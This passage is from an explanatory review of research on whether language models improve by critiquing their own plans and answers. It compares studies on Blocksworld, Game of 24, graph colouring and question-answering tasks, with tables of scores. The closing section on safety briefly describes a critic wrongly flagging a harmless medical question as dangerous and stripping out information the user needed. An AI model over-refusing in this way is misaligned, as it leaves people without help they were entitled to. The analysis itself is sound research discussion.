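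Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write and criticise plans for 100 such problems, stopping when it approved a plan or after 15 rounds. Self-criticism raised the number of problems solved from 40 with a single plan to 55, while using VAL, a program that checks plans without error, raised it to 88.

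Stechly et al. extended the experiment to three more tasks. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24; for 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 × 8) − (4 × 8). In graph colouring, the model colours a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives everything a misleading name, so that "object a craves object b" means one block is on another. Each score in the table is out of 100 problems.

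| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as critic | Reliable checker that names the first error | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions GPT-4 passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 97.1% | 0.5% |

The "collapse" that Stechly et al. describe is clear on graph colouring, where the loop lost at least 14 of its 16 correct answers. The drops were only two problems on Game of 24 and four on Mystery Blocksworld, which could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper left out plain Blocksworld and reported that self-criticism made results worse on every task.

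The critic's error rates explain most of this. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected right and wrong solutions at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were no help in telling them apart. The loop kept discarding correct answers until it ran out of rounds, then returned its last answer. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were 79.6% accurate only because 79.4% of the plans were wrong.

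The critic was much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on Blocksworld and Game of 24. Still, when GPT-4 checked correct Game of 24 answers, it calculated a result of 24 for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct, so it sometimes calculated correctly and then ignored the result. The Blocksworld rates need some caution, because they imply that 82.4% of the verdicts were right, while the paper reports 71.8%.

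Valmeekam and colleagues report a much worse critic on the same task. GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong and rejected only one of the 55 that were right. But the loop ends as soon as the critic approves a plan, so most of the final plans are ones it approved. Repeated checking also gives the critic more chances to approve a wrong plan. If a critic passes 18.6% of wrong plans, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass at least one of 15 wrong plans about 95% of the time. A fairly good critic can therefore approve a wrong plan on most of the problems that the model can't solve.

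The content of the feedback mattered on Blocksworld too, although Stechly et al. conclude that it made little difference overall. A reliable checker that returned only "right" or "wrong" raised the score to 60, and one that also identified the first error raised it to 87. Asking the same question again up to 15 times and using the checker to pick out any correct plan scored 68.

### Larger gains on the same planning tasks

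*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports much larger gains. Gemini 1.5 Pro criticised its own plans for up to ten rounds, again stopping when it approved one. On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model wrote five criticisms of each plan and took the majority verdict. Replacing the model's criticism with a perfect checker gave 91.5%, so self-criticism achieved most of the gain that a perfect checker did.

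In one published run, the model plans to put block 3 on block 2 and, three actions later, to pick up block 2. The critic goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's conditions and writing down where every block is. At the ninth action, it finds that block 3 is still on block 2 and rejects the plan.

Accuracy also rose on other tasks, from 60.7% to 93.2% on problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, and from 57.7% to 75.2% on a task in which a robot finds its way through rooms with keys. It rose less on harder versions of both tasks. On Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

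On plain Blocksworld, both groups found a gain but disagree about its size. On Mystery Blocksworld, the scores moved in opposite directions, with GPT-4 falling from 4% to 0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro rising from 22.3% to 35.2%.

| | GPT-4 experiments | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Gemini 1.5 Pro, October 2024 version |
| Form of the problem | Ordinary English | PDDL, a formal language for planning problems |
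| Solved examples in the planning prompt | One, on plain Blocksworld | 16 |
| Worked checks in the critique prompt | None | Eight, or none |
| Verdicts per plan | One | One, or a vote over five |
| Plain Blocksworld | 40% → 55% | 49.8% → 85.5%, or 89.3% with voting |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% → 0% | 22.3% → 35.2%, or 37.8% with voting |

### Why the planning results differ

Bohnet and colleagues ran two sets of tests that help separate these differences. In one, they removed parts of the critique prompt step by step, using 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks.

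| Critique prompt | First plans | After ten rounds | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, eight worked checks, five votes | 57.1% | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Without voting | 56.2% | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| Also without the worked checks | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also without the rules of the task | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without the request to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

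The instructions made most of the difference. The three-step procedure tells the model to look up an action's conditions, check whether they hold and write out the resulting state. With only a general request to evaluate the plan, the gain shrank to 1.4 points, which is within sampling error, probably because the critic approved many wrong plans almost at once. About 44% of first plans were wrong, but the model averaged only 3.4 calls per problem. Each plan takes one call to write and one to criticise, so that is fewer than two plans per problem.

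Voting added about five points but more than doubled the number of calls. The worked checks added almost nothing. The researchers had used a program to confirm the verdicts in those examples, but the method did about as well without them, which helps the claim that it is intrinsic.

In the other set of tests, Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the prompts from the earlier GPT-4 work. On problems in ordinary English, its score went from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With PDDL and the same kind of reasoning prompt, it went from 39.2% to 65.0%. The newer model was therefore no better than GPT-4 at criticising itself with the older prompts, so the model alone can't explain the larger gains. Detailed instructions and a formal problem statement probably explain most of them.

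The failure of Gemma 2 27B on Blocksworld suggests that the model still matters to some extent. The most direct test would be to give the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the newer instructions, but nobody in these papers did so. The extra solved examples probably helped with the first plans more than with the criticism. Gemini scored about 40% on first plans with one example in PDDL and about 50% with 16.

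The Google DeepMind result shares a weakness with the BBEH tests. The planning prompt tells the model to "provide only the plan", so the critique is the model's first chance to write out where the blocks are after each action. If the model could do this while planning, its first plans might be much better and the gain from criticism smaller. On nine other planning tasks, self-criticism scored higher than published chain-of-thought results on six, tied on one and scored lower on two, including a task about ferrying cars where it scored 61.9% against 95%. This comparison is rough because each task had only 21 problems and the chain-of-thought scores come from another paper.

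The objection that a second pass uses extra computation is weaker here than on arithmetic. A problem can have many valid plans, so correct answers don't concentrate on one option as they do in a vote on a number. When Stechly et al. took the most common of 15 plans from GPT-4 for each Blocksworld problem, that plan was correct 42% of the time, barely more often than a single plan.

### Criticising several answers at once

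Asking a model to revise one answer can hint that the answer is wrong. To avoid this, Li, Yang and Ettinger (*When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 write four separate answers to each question and criticise each answer. The model then answered again with all four answers and criticisms in its prompt. They also tried leaving out the criticisms.

| Test | One answer | Four answers, no criticism | Four answers with criticism |
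|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, similarity score | 66.8 | 60.7 | 72.8 |
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 80.3% | 80.8% | 76.2% |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score measures how closely an answer resembles a good reference answer as opposed to a bad one, so a gain of six points does not mean the model got 6% more questions right. The middle column suggests that the criticisms produced the gain, but they added much less when GPT-3.5 wrote its answers one after another with the earlier ones in view. In that set-up, it scored 70.1 without criticism and 72.9 with it.

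On HotpotQA, the model had the relevant passages in its prompt. Accuracy fell by about four points after revision, based on 1,000 answers that people judged by hand. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell by 13.5 points, so the revised answers also moved further from the expected wording. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, gaining two points on TruthfulQA and losing 3.5 on HotpotQA.

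Li and colleagues then looked at which HotpotQA questions benefited from criticism. They altered the passages to produce more wrong first answers and gave the model ten answers to each question. Criticism helped only when the share of right answers was low enough, which is the break-even condition applied to single questions. The share had to be below about 20% on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

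To apply this rule, a user needs to know how often the model is right, and the model's self-ratings are a poor guide. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate its understanding from −5 to 5 on 20 questions it had always got wrong and 20 it had always got right. It nearly always gave itself 4 or 5 on both sets. They suggest criticising only when the model's answers to a question disagree with one another. This should prevent many needless revisions, but it would also leave uncorrected any mistake the model makes consistently.

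### Restating the task

A second pass may help even if it contains no criticism. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call Self-Thought, in which a model describes the task before trying it again. The description lists the key values and constraints, states a more general version of the problem, and recasts the problem as a programming task with named inputs. The model then solves the problem with this description in its prompt. They compared Self-Thought with a version of Self-Refine that used no correct answers.

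The table gives average accuracy after one revision on five tests: Game of 24, word sorting, finding a checkmate in one move, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics problems.

| Model | First answers | Self-Refine | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

For GPT-4o mini, most of the gain came from two tests whose answers are easy to check. Its score rose from 38.8% to 87.8% on Game of 24 and from 55% to 100% on word sorting. On Game of 24, it corrected 83% of its wrong answers and changed 5% of its right ones to wrong ones, compared with 18% and 63% with Self-Refine. The AIME gains are less certain, because a rise from 20% to 30% is only three problems.

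Self-Thought may not revise the earlier answer. The paper's algorithm passes that answer to the model in both steps, but the printed prompts contain only the question and, in the second step, the description. If the experiments used the prompts as printed, the model solved the problem again from a better prompt without seeing its first answer. The gains would still be real, but a user could skip the first answer and save a call. Some simpler alternatives did worse, including a plain summary of the task and a single prompt that combined the description with the answer.

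Wan and colleagues report that Self-Thought did as well as or better than a vote over three or five answers on o3-mini. They set the number of votes equal to the number of rounds, but each round takes two calls. Five rounds therefore take 11 calls, including one for the first answer, while five votes take five.

More rounds didn't always help. Qwen2.5-7B's score on word sorting rose from 13.8% to 66.3% after one round of Self-Thought, then fell in every later round to 35% after the fifth. A variant for small models, which supplies a task description from GPT-4o mini, raised Llama-3.3-70B's average score from 28% to 62%. The researchers chose descriptions that had led GPT-4o mini to a correct answer, so that gain depends on another model and on the answer key.

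The Self-Refine results suggest that a second pass doesn't always help, even when answers are easy to check. A Game of 24 answer can be checked with simple arithmetic, yet Self-Refine cut DeepSeek-R1's score from 84.7% to 52.0%. Some of these losses may come from the format of the answers rather than bad revisions. On the same test, o3-mini's score fell from 86.7% to zero with another method, in which the model writes a checklist, and a model that strong is unlikely to have spoiled every correct answer through bad reasoning. Still, the contrast with SAT and Blocksworld is consistent with the results Bohnet and colleagues got when they shortened their prompt. Self-criticism helped most where the prompt specified exactly which check to carry out.

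### Style and safety

Style and safety are well suited to revision without feedback, because a model can often tell whether a reply is rude, hard to read or openly harmful just by reading it. A polite reply also has many acceptable versions, so a rewrite is less likely to turn a good answer into a bad one. This fits the results of Madaan and colleagues, who found large gains on dialogue and almost none on mathematics.

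These gains are harder to interpret than gains on puzzles. As Stechly et al. point out, the tasks here have no formal standard of correctness, so human judges or another model must score the output. A judge may prefer a revised text because it is longer or more fluent. The first prompt may also not have asked for the quality being scored, as in Bai et al.'s harmlessness revisions.

False alarms are a problem here too. If a critic flags a harmless medical question as dangerous, the revision may remove the information the user needed, while a score that measures only harmfulness would stay the same or even improve.
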